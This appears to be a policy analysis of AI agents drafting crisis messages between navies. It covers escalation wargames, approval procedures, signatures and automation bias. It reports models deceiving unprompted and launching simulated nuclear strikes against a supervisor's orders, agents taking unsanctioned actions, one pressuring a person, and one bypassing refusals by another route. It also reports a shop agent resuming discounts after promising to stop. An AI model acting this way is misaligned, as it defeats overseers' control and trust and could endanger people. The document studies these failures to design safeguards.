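The rule also distorted some results. A LessWrong post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. Two of the three full-scale nuclear wars came from accidents, and only Gemini chose one deliberately. In one of the accidental wars, Gemini predicted a nuclear threat and GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, so the prediction was fairly good until the rule made the action more severe. Accidents in the simulation could only escalate an action, whereas a real mix-up can also delay or weaken an attack.

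### How far the games produced the escalation

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A game could also end through surrender, mutual destruction or the turn limit, but the rules list no ending by agreement. Payne finds it alarming that the models made no concessions, and suspects that the cause is either their training or a belief that any concession ruins a reputation. The scoring seems at least as good an explanation, because a model that conceded would have lost territory and could not have obtained a settlement in return.

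Dustin League and William Dawson (2026) got quite different results with a different design in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* In their simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, the AI players set their own goals and could make any move they liked. The players found ways out of the crisis, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They found ways out again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The game turned nuclear only when that side was also given an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

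League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which differences from Payne's design mattered. If goals do matter this much, the wording of an agent's instructions could determine how it behaves. "Arrange the rescue of survivors" might produce a much calmer agent than "resolve the incident in our favour", even with the same model and limits.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training data. Classic books on nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats and resolve, and far fewer texts explain how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment discussed here tested it by changing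 the training texts.

Other researchers have varied the prompt directly. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds a sentence to some versions of its scenarios, either saying that the threat endangers national survival or drawing attention to a nuclear option. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives models the same strategic problem in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese. Its subtitle, "Try Asking It in Japanese", implies that the language affects the advice. The prompt is extreme because it states that the model's leaders expect it to win, that a launch wins at once and that the other side cannot retaliate. Even so, navies that speak different languages would be wise to test an agent in each language it will use.

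### The CSIS benchmark of foreign policy decisions

A benchmark from CSIS and the data company Scale AI covers many more cases than Payne's study, but in less detail. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 short scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances for *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, then varied the countries involved to produce more than 66,000 questions. For each question, seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, recommended one of two or three courses of action.

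The models differed most over escalation. Qwen2 72B and the small version of Llama 3.1 recommended force significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers added a middle option between force and restraint (a threat or show of force, or sometimes a cyber operation), Gemini usually chose it. A model with this tendency would be poorly suited to a staff that writes to an adversary, because a threat is itself a message and the model may treat it as the moderate choice.

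The advice also depended on the country. When given only two options, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. Jensen and colleagues suspect that the models associate behaviour with types of government, but draw no firm conclusion. British and Chinese officers who asked the same model for advice on the same collision might therefore get differently worded drafts.

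The models were much more alike on cooperation, and all usually recommended joining and keeping agreements. This is consistent with Payne's finding that models never conceded anything. The benchmark asked about trade deals and treaties as well as crises, and a model could recommend cooperation without losing a game.

The benchmark has no correct answers, and the researchers did not put the same questions to human experts. They tested only in English. They evaluated the commercial models in December 2024, so the ranking is out of date. The benchmark also measures only single recommendations. None of the seven models had to write a message or keep to a mandate, and a model that gives cautious advice once might behave differently after an adversary has argued with it for an hour.

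### Bargaining within instructions

Most tests of whether AI agents respect their negotiating limits have used low-stakes deals. Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) had six AI agents negotiate over a development project. Each agent had a secret minimum score, much like a negotiator's instructions on the least they may accept. GPT-4 rarely proposed a deal below its own minimum, and weaker models did so more often. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI buyers and sellers haggle over consumer goods, and some buyers agreed to prices above their budgets.

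People can also talk an agent out of its limits. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. Staff persuaded it to give discounts until it was selling some goods at a loss. When someone questioned the discounts, it said it would end them but resumed them within days. It also told customers it would deliver orders in person, which a language model cannot do. The staff were playing around, but an adversary's negotiators would have more patience and better reasons to push.

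A chatbot's mistaken promise has already cost a company money. Air Canada's website chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy did not allow it. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. One case does not show how often chatbots make such mistakes, and Air Canada's may have been a simpler program than today's language models.

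A newer test, *TradeWar* (2026), comes closer to diplomacy by having AI agents negotiate a simplified, anonymised trade conflict and adapt as the talks go on. It warns that methods for making agents more persuasive could be misused in diplomacy, and says it should not be used as policy advice. Tariffs are also easier to score than a ceasefire, in which one side may value an hour without fighting more than any territory.

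The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could authorise an agent to arrange only the rescue of survivors, have the other side offer something attractive outside that limit, and count how often the agent accepted over several hundred runs. They could repeat the test with a deadline, a long conversation, or an opponent who falsely claims that the admiral has already agreed. One unauthorised offer in 200 conversations, which would be a good rate for a shop, would probably be too many for a navy in a crisis.

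In the most relevant crisis experiment, Rongwu Xu and colleagues ran simulations in 2025 with 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1. According to the summary by Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, some models deceived others without being instructed to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not eliminate these behaviours. The experiment did not test whether models would also ignore limits on what they could offer an adversary. A model that ignores a ban on nuclear strikes might do so, but models may be more or less careful with words than with weapons.

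Outside simulations, AI agents took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 cybersecurity test, and one pressured a real person. The test did not involve diplomacy, so it does not measure how often an agent would fail when communicating with a foreign navy.

### Experiments before 2025

Much of the current debate began with a study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight AI agents each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. They could send messages, negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, ten times each in three scenarios. One scenario was neutral, one began with an invasion and one began with a cyberattack.

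All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Even in the neutral setting, only GPT-4 de-escalated to any real extent. One explanation, which Rivera and colleagues offered and Panda and Reddie later developed, is that writers on international relations have studied escalation more than de-escalation.

In that study, another language model described the consequences of the agents' actions. Glenn Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, objects to this kind of design because the narrating model can itself make a crisis worse. He argues that nobody should base policy or crisis response on such games without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and he would use them only to look for faults in AI agents. By that standard, a game can provide good reason to keep an agent off the channel,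 but not enough reason to connect it.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applied Rivera's design to realistic conflict zones and examined whether the models' military choices were lawful. This test is useful for targeting, but the law of war barely regulates most messages, so a model could pass and still offer a truce without authority.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate the same teams. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the framing of the scenario strongly affected them. The published results were somewhat more mixed, since the models and the experts agreed on many broad choices but differed over particular actions. Telling the model that its players were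 pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An agent that simulates everyone in much the same way will be poor at predicting an unusual adversary.

Meta's Cicero, the best-known AI negotiator, played 40 online games of Diplomacy against 82 people in 2022. Diplomacy is a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War. Cicero scored more than twice the average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. A planning program chose its moves, and a language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. Meta meant it to be largely honest, but Cicero broke its promises when the plan changed, and other researchers later found cases of planned deception. Messages that match an agent's plan would be valuable in a crisis, as long as somebody stops the agent from changing the plan after the adversary has relied on those messages.

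*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, ran before language models could hold a long conversation. People played out a crisis in East Asia between forces with many autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably understand human signals badly, especially signals meant to calm a crisis. This was one exploratory game in which people imagined how machines would behave, so the conclusion about misreading was a hypothesis. Payne was later able to use predictions to test it on actual models.

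### Human players and newer models

Human players also escalate. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 Pentagon wargame with senior officials, a conflict in Europe ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions. League and Dawson note that wargames push players towards action, because doing nothing feels like a waste of the game. If people behave this way too, a model should be judged against the officer who would otherwise write the message.

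Few experiments can show whether AI models behave differently from people in a crisis. Rivera's group thought that people in similar games were more cautious than the models it tested, and the experts in Lamparth's study give this some support. More recently, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave six models the same background reading and choices as groups of students in simulations that included crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compared eight models in a dispute over Greenland with the behaviour of real governments in territorial crises since 1945. Students lack experience and historical governments faced other choices, so neither is an ideal stand-in for a duty officer. Panda and Reddie point out that games between AI models are evidence about the models and not about people. This limits the use of such games for predicting wars, but they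 can still inform decisions about which systems to let communicate with an adversary.

Newer models may behave differently. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that Payne's scenarios were extreme and that he did not use the companies' top models, which a defence ministry presumably would. The companies have since released newer models than the three he tested. But Payne found that those three resembled earlier models from the same companies, which he had tested in simpler games of cooperation and betrayal. In those games, Gemini was ruthless, and OpenAI's models cooperated even when they lost heavily by doing so. A company's training may therefore have similar effects on more than one version of its models.

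A navy could not rely on such a resemblance, because GPT-5.2 itself stopped acting with restraint when it faced a deadline. The navy would have to test the exact version it planned to use, with the instructions and tools the model would have at sea, and repeat the tests after each update.

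## Approving each message or setting limits in advance

Testing an AI model makes bad drafts rarer but does not eliminate them, so a navy also needs a way to catch the rest. A sensible navy would probably approve some messages individually and authorise others in advance, within set limits. The debate is therefore mostly about which messages need individual approval.

### The steps between a draft and a sent message

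In an approval procedure, the AI system drafts a message and someone checks it against the mandate. A person with authority over that kind of message then approves, changes or rejects it. Once the message is approved, the system attaches proof of the approval, sends the message and keeps a record. If the message turns out to be wrong, someone must correct or withdraw it.

Governments already divide the work on human messages in a similar way. A sample telegram in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Handbook Volume 5 Handbook 2* (2007) lists the officer who drafted it, the officer who approved it and the offices that cleared it. In the US Navy, according to the training text *Preparing The Message*, a releaser validates the contents and authorises transmission in the name of the command. This is usually the commanding officer, who may delegate the job. These procedures mostly cover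 messages within one government, but an AI system could act as the drafter under them.

Software can do part of the mandate check. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), a general guide to building AI agents, describes a program that blocks forbidden actions, clears low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. On the patrol vessel, the program might block any message that mentions nuclear weapons, clear position reports and send the rest to an officer. It should be separate from the model that drafts the messages, because a model that misunderstood its mandate while writing would probably make the same mistake while checking.

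The system has to wait until the officer decides. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that agents in several commercial products now similarly pause before a consequential action, show a person structured information, and resume only after an explicit decision that the system records.

A rejection also has to cover other ways of doing the same thing. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If an officer rejects an offer to withdraw, the agent should not be able to come back a minute later with a suggestion that both ships "create some space".

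The system must send exactly the text that the officer approved, so any later edit or translation needs a new approval. The record should include the draft, the officer's changes, what was on the screen, and the times of approval and delivery. Numbering the messages helps with corrections. A duty officer should be able to send "Message 14 is under review, do not act on it" without asking anyone, even if only an admiral can decide what replaces message 14.

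### What the reviewer has to see

Many AI products ask for approval badly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts that ask whether to allow an action but give no context, so the user is essentially guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do.

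*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a plain summary of the action, whether anyone can undo it, why the agent wants to take it, and what happens if nobody responds. The user should also be able to edit the action before approving it. An officer who reviews a message to an adversary needs some further things:

- the exact words, in the language in which they will go out, with a translation that the drafting system did not produce
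- the adversary's last message in full, and anything the agent has already told them
- the source and age of every factual claim
- the part of the mandate that permits the message
- what the other side could expect if it replied "agreed"
- where both sides' ships are now

The sources matter because a reviewer cannot tell from the wording of "The manoeuvre was unintended" whether it is true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone.

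A better display may not produce better decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that stated a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In a crisis, such a display might mainly lead the officer to approve messages sooner.

A simple precaution is for the officer to write down what the message should say before seeing the draft. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it. Writing the note might take a minute or two, which is reasonable for an offer but too long for a safety call.

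### Proof that an officer approved the message

An admiral's name at the bottom of a message doesn't prove the message is genuine, since anyone can type it. During the war in Ukraine, hackers released a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy urging surrender, and in 2023 Russian border regions received a fake broadcast of President Putin declaring martial law, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (2025).

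The standard technical answer is a digital signature. The officer holds a secret key, and the other navy has the matching public key, received in peacetime. The officer's device uses the secret key and the exact text to produce a code, which the other navy checks with the public key. If anyone has changed a word, the check fails. The signed text should include the time and a serial number, so that nobody can record a genuine message and replay it later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* describes a workshop whose participants wanted cryptographic checks at every stage of a crisis message's journey.

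A signature shows only that someone used the key. If the key is stored on the agent's server, the agent can sign its own offers, so the key should stay on a device that only the officer can operate. Even then, the signature does not show that the officer read the text.

Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, proposes that crisis terminals also check the sender's fingerprint, iris, face or voice, though he rates voice checks as easy to misuse. He also suggests preset codes for particular messages, such as "No launch detected". Two navies that used AI agents could extend this by agreeing on separate signatures for automated messages and for messages an officer has approved. An offer or threat with only the automated signature would then have no standing.

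This would help with a problem Steins describes on the US–Russian deconfliction line in Syria. In his account, Russia began to use the line for ambiguous threats, and each side came to doubt whether the other's messages were sincere. An officer answering such a line needs to know what kind of message has arrived as well as who sent it.

### Whether to tell the adversary that a machine is involved

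Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop in which experts worked through a scenario where China blockaded Taiwan. The experts had intelligence that China had taken people out of its decision-making loop. They could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen China's moves, which made its intentions very hard to interpret. An honest label on an AI agent's messages would remove some of that uncertainty.

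But the label could also make the adversary less forgiving. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans if the adversary's weapon used AI than if only a human operator was involved. The experiment was about deaths, so its result may not apply to a badly worded message. An adversary that knows it is talking to a machine may also try to trick it.

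The most useful thing to disclose is whether a person decided to send the message. If an officer has read and approved an AI-written draft, it is the officer's message, and labelling it as AI-written might wrongly suggest that nobody is responsible for it. If the system sends a message under a standing authorisation, the other side should know. The state could disclose this in the same opening notice that would help it disown an unauthorised offer, along with what signature an offer needs and how to reach a person. Disclosure may encourage the other side to try to trick the system, but a system that is easily tricked should not be on the channel anyway.

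### The proposal for approval by a senior officer

*Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, by Naomi Solomon of Stanford University, contains the closest published proposal to an approval rule for crisis messages. It would require a human official to approve the output of any language model used in "crisis-sensitive or strategic planning contexts" before anyone acts on it. The official would have to hold at least the rank of O-5 (lieutenant colonel in the US Army or commander in the Navy) or be a designated civilian equivalent. A log would record the prompt, the output and a brief justification, and the approver would bear legal and ethical responsibility for the result.

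Solomon also wants regular tests of whether models escalate in simulated crises, and immediate suspension of any model that fails. Propaganda and other influence material would need approval from an operator and then from a review board with experts in AI and information warfare.

The log is a good idea, and requiring a justification would make it harder to approve a draft without thinking. The proposal is mainly about planning, but a message to an adversary in a crisis would presumably count as operational use of a model's output.

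The requirement relies on rank, but for messages the approver's authority over the subject matters more. A commander who runs a logistics office meets the requirement but has no authority to offer a foreign navy anything. A lieutenant on watch does not meet it, yet may be the only person who can approve a warning before a second collision.

### The patrol vessel's three messages

The table lists who approves each of the three messages that the navy in the invented case might send after the collision. All times in the table and in the account that follows are assumptions chosen to illustrate the procedure.

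| Message | Approver | Assumed time limit | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uncrewed vessel, disabled, keep clear," with its position | The fleet commander approves the wording before the patrol, and the vessel sends it alone | 30 seconds | The watch officer ashore calls by radio |
| "The manoeuvre was unintended" | The admiral in charge of the operation, after an engineer has checked the steering data | 15 minutes | The watch officer sends a holding message |
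| "We propose that both sides withdraw" | The defence minister, or an admiral with a written mandate from the minister | 60 minutes | No offer goes out, and an officer keeps talking to the other side |

The collision happens at 10:00, and the safety call goes out within the limit. At 10:05 the foreign captain demands an explanation and says he will board the vessel at 10:20. The admiral starts the approval at once, but the satellite link is poor and the engineer will not have the steering data until 10:35.

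If the system were set to send the draft when time ran out, at 10:20 it would assert something nobody had checked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that an agent pause when nobody responds, and that is the right default here. But if the navy sends nothing, the captain will probably board.

At 10:15 the watch officer sends a holding message: "We have received your demand. We are establishing the cause. An officer will reply by 10:40." The navy then has to reply by 10:40, even if only to say that the cause is still unknown. In the meantime, the admiral can find out within minutes whether anyone ordered the vessel to approach the warship. If nobody did, he can approve a statement saying so, without claiming to know why the vessel turned.

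The captain may board anyway. A faster approval would have helped only if the admiral had been willing to guess. A false statement would make matters worse if the data later showed that an operator had steered into the warship.

The proposal to withdraw goes out of date while it waits for approval. Staff cannot reach the minister until 11:50, and he approves the draft at noon, an hour late. By then the captain has attached a tow line to the patrol vessel. If the agent now sends "We propose that both sides withdraw", the captain can accept and leave with the vessel in tow. An approval should therefore lapse at a stated time, or as soon as either side boards, fires or brings in more ships. An officer should check those conditions just before the agent sends the message.

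Nearly all the delay came from finding the minister. He could have avoided it by giving the admiral a written mandate before the patrol, for example to offer a mutual withdrawal of up to five nautical miles for up to 12 hours. The admiral could then have approved the offer by about 10:45, and the agent would have needed no authority of its own.

A mandate that sets limits in advance can be short. The CIA's *Authority to Release Cables* (2012), a declassified form, has spaces for the name of the officer who may release cables, the period and limits of that authority, and its cancellation. One completed copy allows the officer to release cables only on personnel matters in a single career group.

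### How many bad drafts get past a reviewer

Suppose that 2% of an agent's drafts exceed its mandate and that a reviewer catches 80% of those. Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has published measured rates for crisis messages. The share of drafts that exceed the mandate and still get sent would be 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4%, down from 2% without review.

A 0.4% chance that any one message is unauthorised becomes a much larger risk over a whole crisis, which may involve many messages. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 messages is unauthorised is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%.

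If a second reviewer also catches 80% of bad drafts and makes mistakes independently of the first, only 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.0008 of messages, or 0.08%, are bad and get through. Over 50 messages, the chance of at least one bad message getting through falls to about 4%.

Two officers who look at the same screen will usually gain less than this. Suppose the first officer missed a bad draft because the screen did not show that the minister had narrowed the mandate an hour earlier. The second officer would not know this either. If every missed draft were like this, the second review would catch nothing and the risk would stay at 18%. If the second review caught 40% of what the first officer missed, the risk would be about 11%. The officers would catch more if they had different information. For example, one could check the draft against the minister's latest instructions while the other checked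 its factual claims with the operations staff.

The risk also depends on the drafting system. If an adversary's persistent pressure raised the share of bad drafts from 2% to 10%, the risk with one reviewer would rise to about 64%. If only 10 of the 50 messages were free text and the other 40 were fixed phrases that could not contain an offer, the risk with one reviewer would be about 4%. Adding an independent reviewer to all 50 messages would reduce the risk by the same amount but require more officers.

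### Evidence on automation bias

Research gives some idea of how realistic it is to assume that a reviewer catches 80% of bad drafts. The largest relevant experiment is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and they could usually change their answer.

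People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after advice from the AI. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People also switched more often when the task was harder. Switching was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was correct. The result suggests that a short course might leave officers just familiar enough with AI to trust it too much, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

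In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Among trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for other differences.

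This is encouraging, but the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. An officer who rejects a sound offer mostly loses time, but one who rejects a sound safety call may cause an accident. Kahn and colleagues put the *Vincennes* disaster in this category, because the crew disregarded correct output from the ship's combat system. The cadets took their survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, and neither group was under real pressure. Identifying an aircraft by its shape also has a right answer that anyone can check against a guide, whereas judging the tone of a reassurance does not.

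Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. When experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Many of the other studies used online workers with little reason to check carefully. An admiral who has negotiated with the other navy before might therefore do better than the survey experiments suggest.

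Time pressure may affect the severity of errors more than their frequency. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists used an AI to help estimate how much of a tissue sample was tumour. In about 7% of 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment because the AI was wrong. This rate was the same with and without time pressure, but the errors were larger under pressure. There were only 38 such cases, so the comparison is tentative. If officers behave the same way, those in a hurry might approve bad drafts no more often than usual, but the bad drafts they approve might be worse.

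People can also review work actively and still miss its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They ran tests and inspected its work, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed hidden defects, and they were as confident when they missed defects as when they caught them. An officer might similarly check a draft's grammar, tone and coordinates without asking whether anyone has authority to make the promise it contains.

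*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that users who see many approval prompts start to approve them without scrutiny, and cites Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately. An adversary could send an agent 30 trivial questions followed by an important one, hoping the officer would approve the last reply out of habit.

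Most of this research comes from offices, hospitals and online surveys. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. An experienced negotiator with an hour to spare could catch more than the assumed 80% of bad drafts, and a tired lieutenant at four in the morning could catch far fewer.

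### The dispute over standing authorisation

The most obvious argument for standing authorisation is speed, because a warning that waits for approval may arrive too late to prevent a collision. Annett and Giordano add that the tempo of operations leaves little time for reflection, so a person who formally decides may in practice only supervise. An officer who approves a draft every ten seconds may exercise less judgment than one who wrote the limits in peacetime, with lawyers and a week to think.

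The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop on nuclear command systems. Participants were less worried about AI outputs that people could check without time pressure than about those meant to support a rapid decision. A message that lawyers have approved word for word before a patrol fits the less worrying category well.

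Supporters of per-message approval can accept this for fixed texts and still object to anything looser, because limits written in advance account only for situations their author imagined. Suppose a standing authorisation lets an agent "discuss arrangements for the rescue of survivors", and the foreign captain offers to take the survivors to his own port. The subject is within the limit, but if the agent agrees, it might hand over its own navy's sailors as prisoners. Supporters of advance limits usually reply that a well-drafted authorisation would exclude this. That may be true, but the drafters of rules of engagement have never closed every such gap.

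Lost communications make a stronger case for letting the system act alone. If an adversary jams the link to shore, a system that needs approval for each message will go silent just when the other side most needs information. Participants in the same workshop thought that AI might eventually allow operations to continue without communications. But, as with Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, nobody could then revoke the agent's authority, and an adversary would have a reason to jam the link. The most defensible compromise is for the agent to keep repeating its approved safety messages and add that it has lost contact with its operators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) proposes a more robust hotline that would let leaders keep talking to each other when nuclear command systems fail.

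Acknowledgements look harmless, and governments already treat them as routine, so having an admiral approve each one would waste his attention. Under U.S. Department of State (2004) rules, a communications centre that received a FLASH telegram, the most urgent kind, had to acknowledge it and give the time of receipt.

Even a short message can commit a state. If a foreign captain radios "We will tow your vessel to port, acknowledge" and the agent replies "Acknowledged", the captain may take this as consent. "Understood" and "no objection" are worse. A fixed reply solves most of the problem: "We received your message at 10:05. This is not agreement." Agents should not have standing authorisation to write their own acknowledgements, because a language model's polite wording may easily turn confirmation of receipt into agreement.

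The last major argument for approving each message is that delay can calm a crisis. In October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers discussed the Soviet missiles in Cuba for almost a week before announcing a response, and in that time several of them moved away from an immediate air strike. Chivvis and Kavanagh found that AI might slow decisions, because leaders would want to question its advice, and that the delay could be worthwhile if it made them consider more options. They also warned that a slow government can lose the initiative.

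Delay calms people only if they can tolerate it. Kennedy had time because the Soviet government did not yet know that he had found the missiles. The foreign captain in the hypothetical case knows what happened to his ship and is waiting for an answer. A prompt acknowledgement followed by a slow, careful reply would probably calm him more than either a quick offer or an hour's silence. The value of delay is therefore a good reason to have a human approve each offer or threat, but not a reason to hold back an acknowledgement.

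### Automatic pauses

A navy could also let an agent send messages within set limits but make it stop and wait for a person when certain things happen. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* proposes something like this for combat. Stock exchanges have "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, and the exchanges extended these to individual shares after the "flash crash" of May 2010. The article suggests that treaties could require similar breakers in military AI. If a conflict escalated too quickly by an agreed measure, both sides' systems would pause or scale back offensive action but continue surveillance.

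One objection is that pauses could favour an aggressor who reached his goals without triggering them. The article answers that the measure could take account of subtler aggression and that defenders could still respond in proportion. It also concedes that a defender may have to accept some tactical defeats to avoid a wider war. Few defence ministries would agree to that, and even fewer would trust an adversary's breaker to work.

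Pauses are easier to apply to messages, because one navy can adopt them alone and lose little. Its agent could stop whenever a draft contained a condition, a deadline or a promise about moving forces. It could also stop when the adversary raised a subject outside the agreed list, when the exchange suddenly sped up, or when either side fired. Safety calls and receipts would continue during a pause, as surveillance does in the combat proposal.

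The trigger for a pause is hard to recognise. An agent that does not identify its message as an offer will not pause before sending it. A separate program that looks for words such as "if", "until" and "withdraw" would catch the obvious cases but produce many false alarms. Software with better methods of assessing risk might do better, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no commercial product that used this approach.

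The workload from the pauses is also hard to predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A navy would therefore have to measure how often its own agent paused in exercises before deciding how many officers to put on watch.

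An adversary could also deliberately force a pause by raising a forbidden subject. This would do little harm if an officer were ready to take over the conversation, but if one officer were watching a dozen vessels, the foreign captain might get only automatic receipts.
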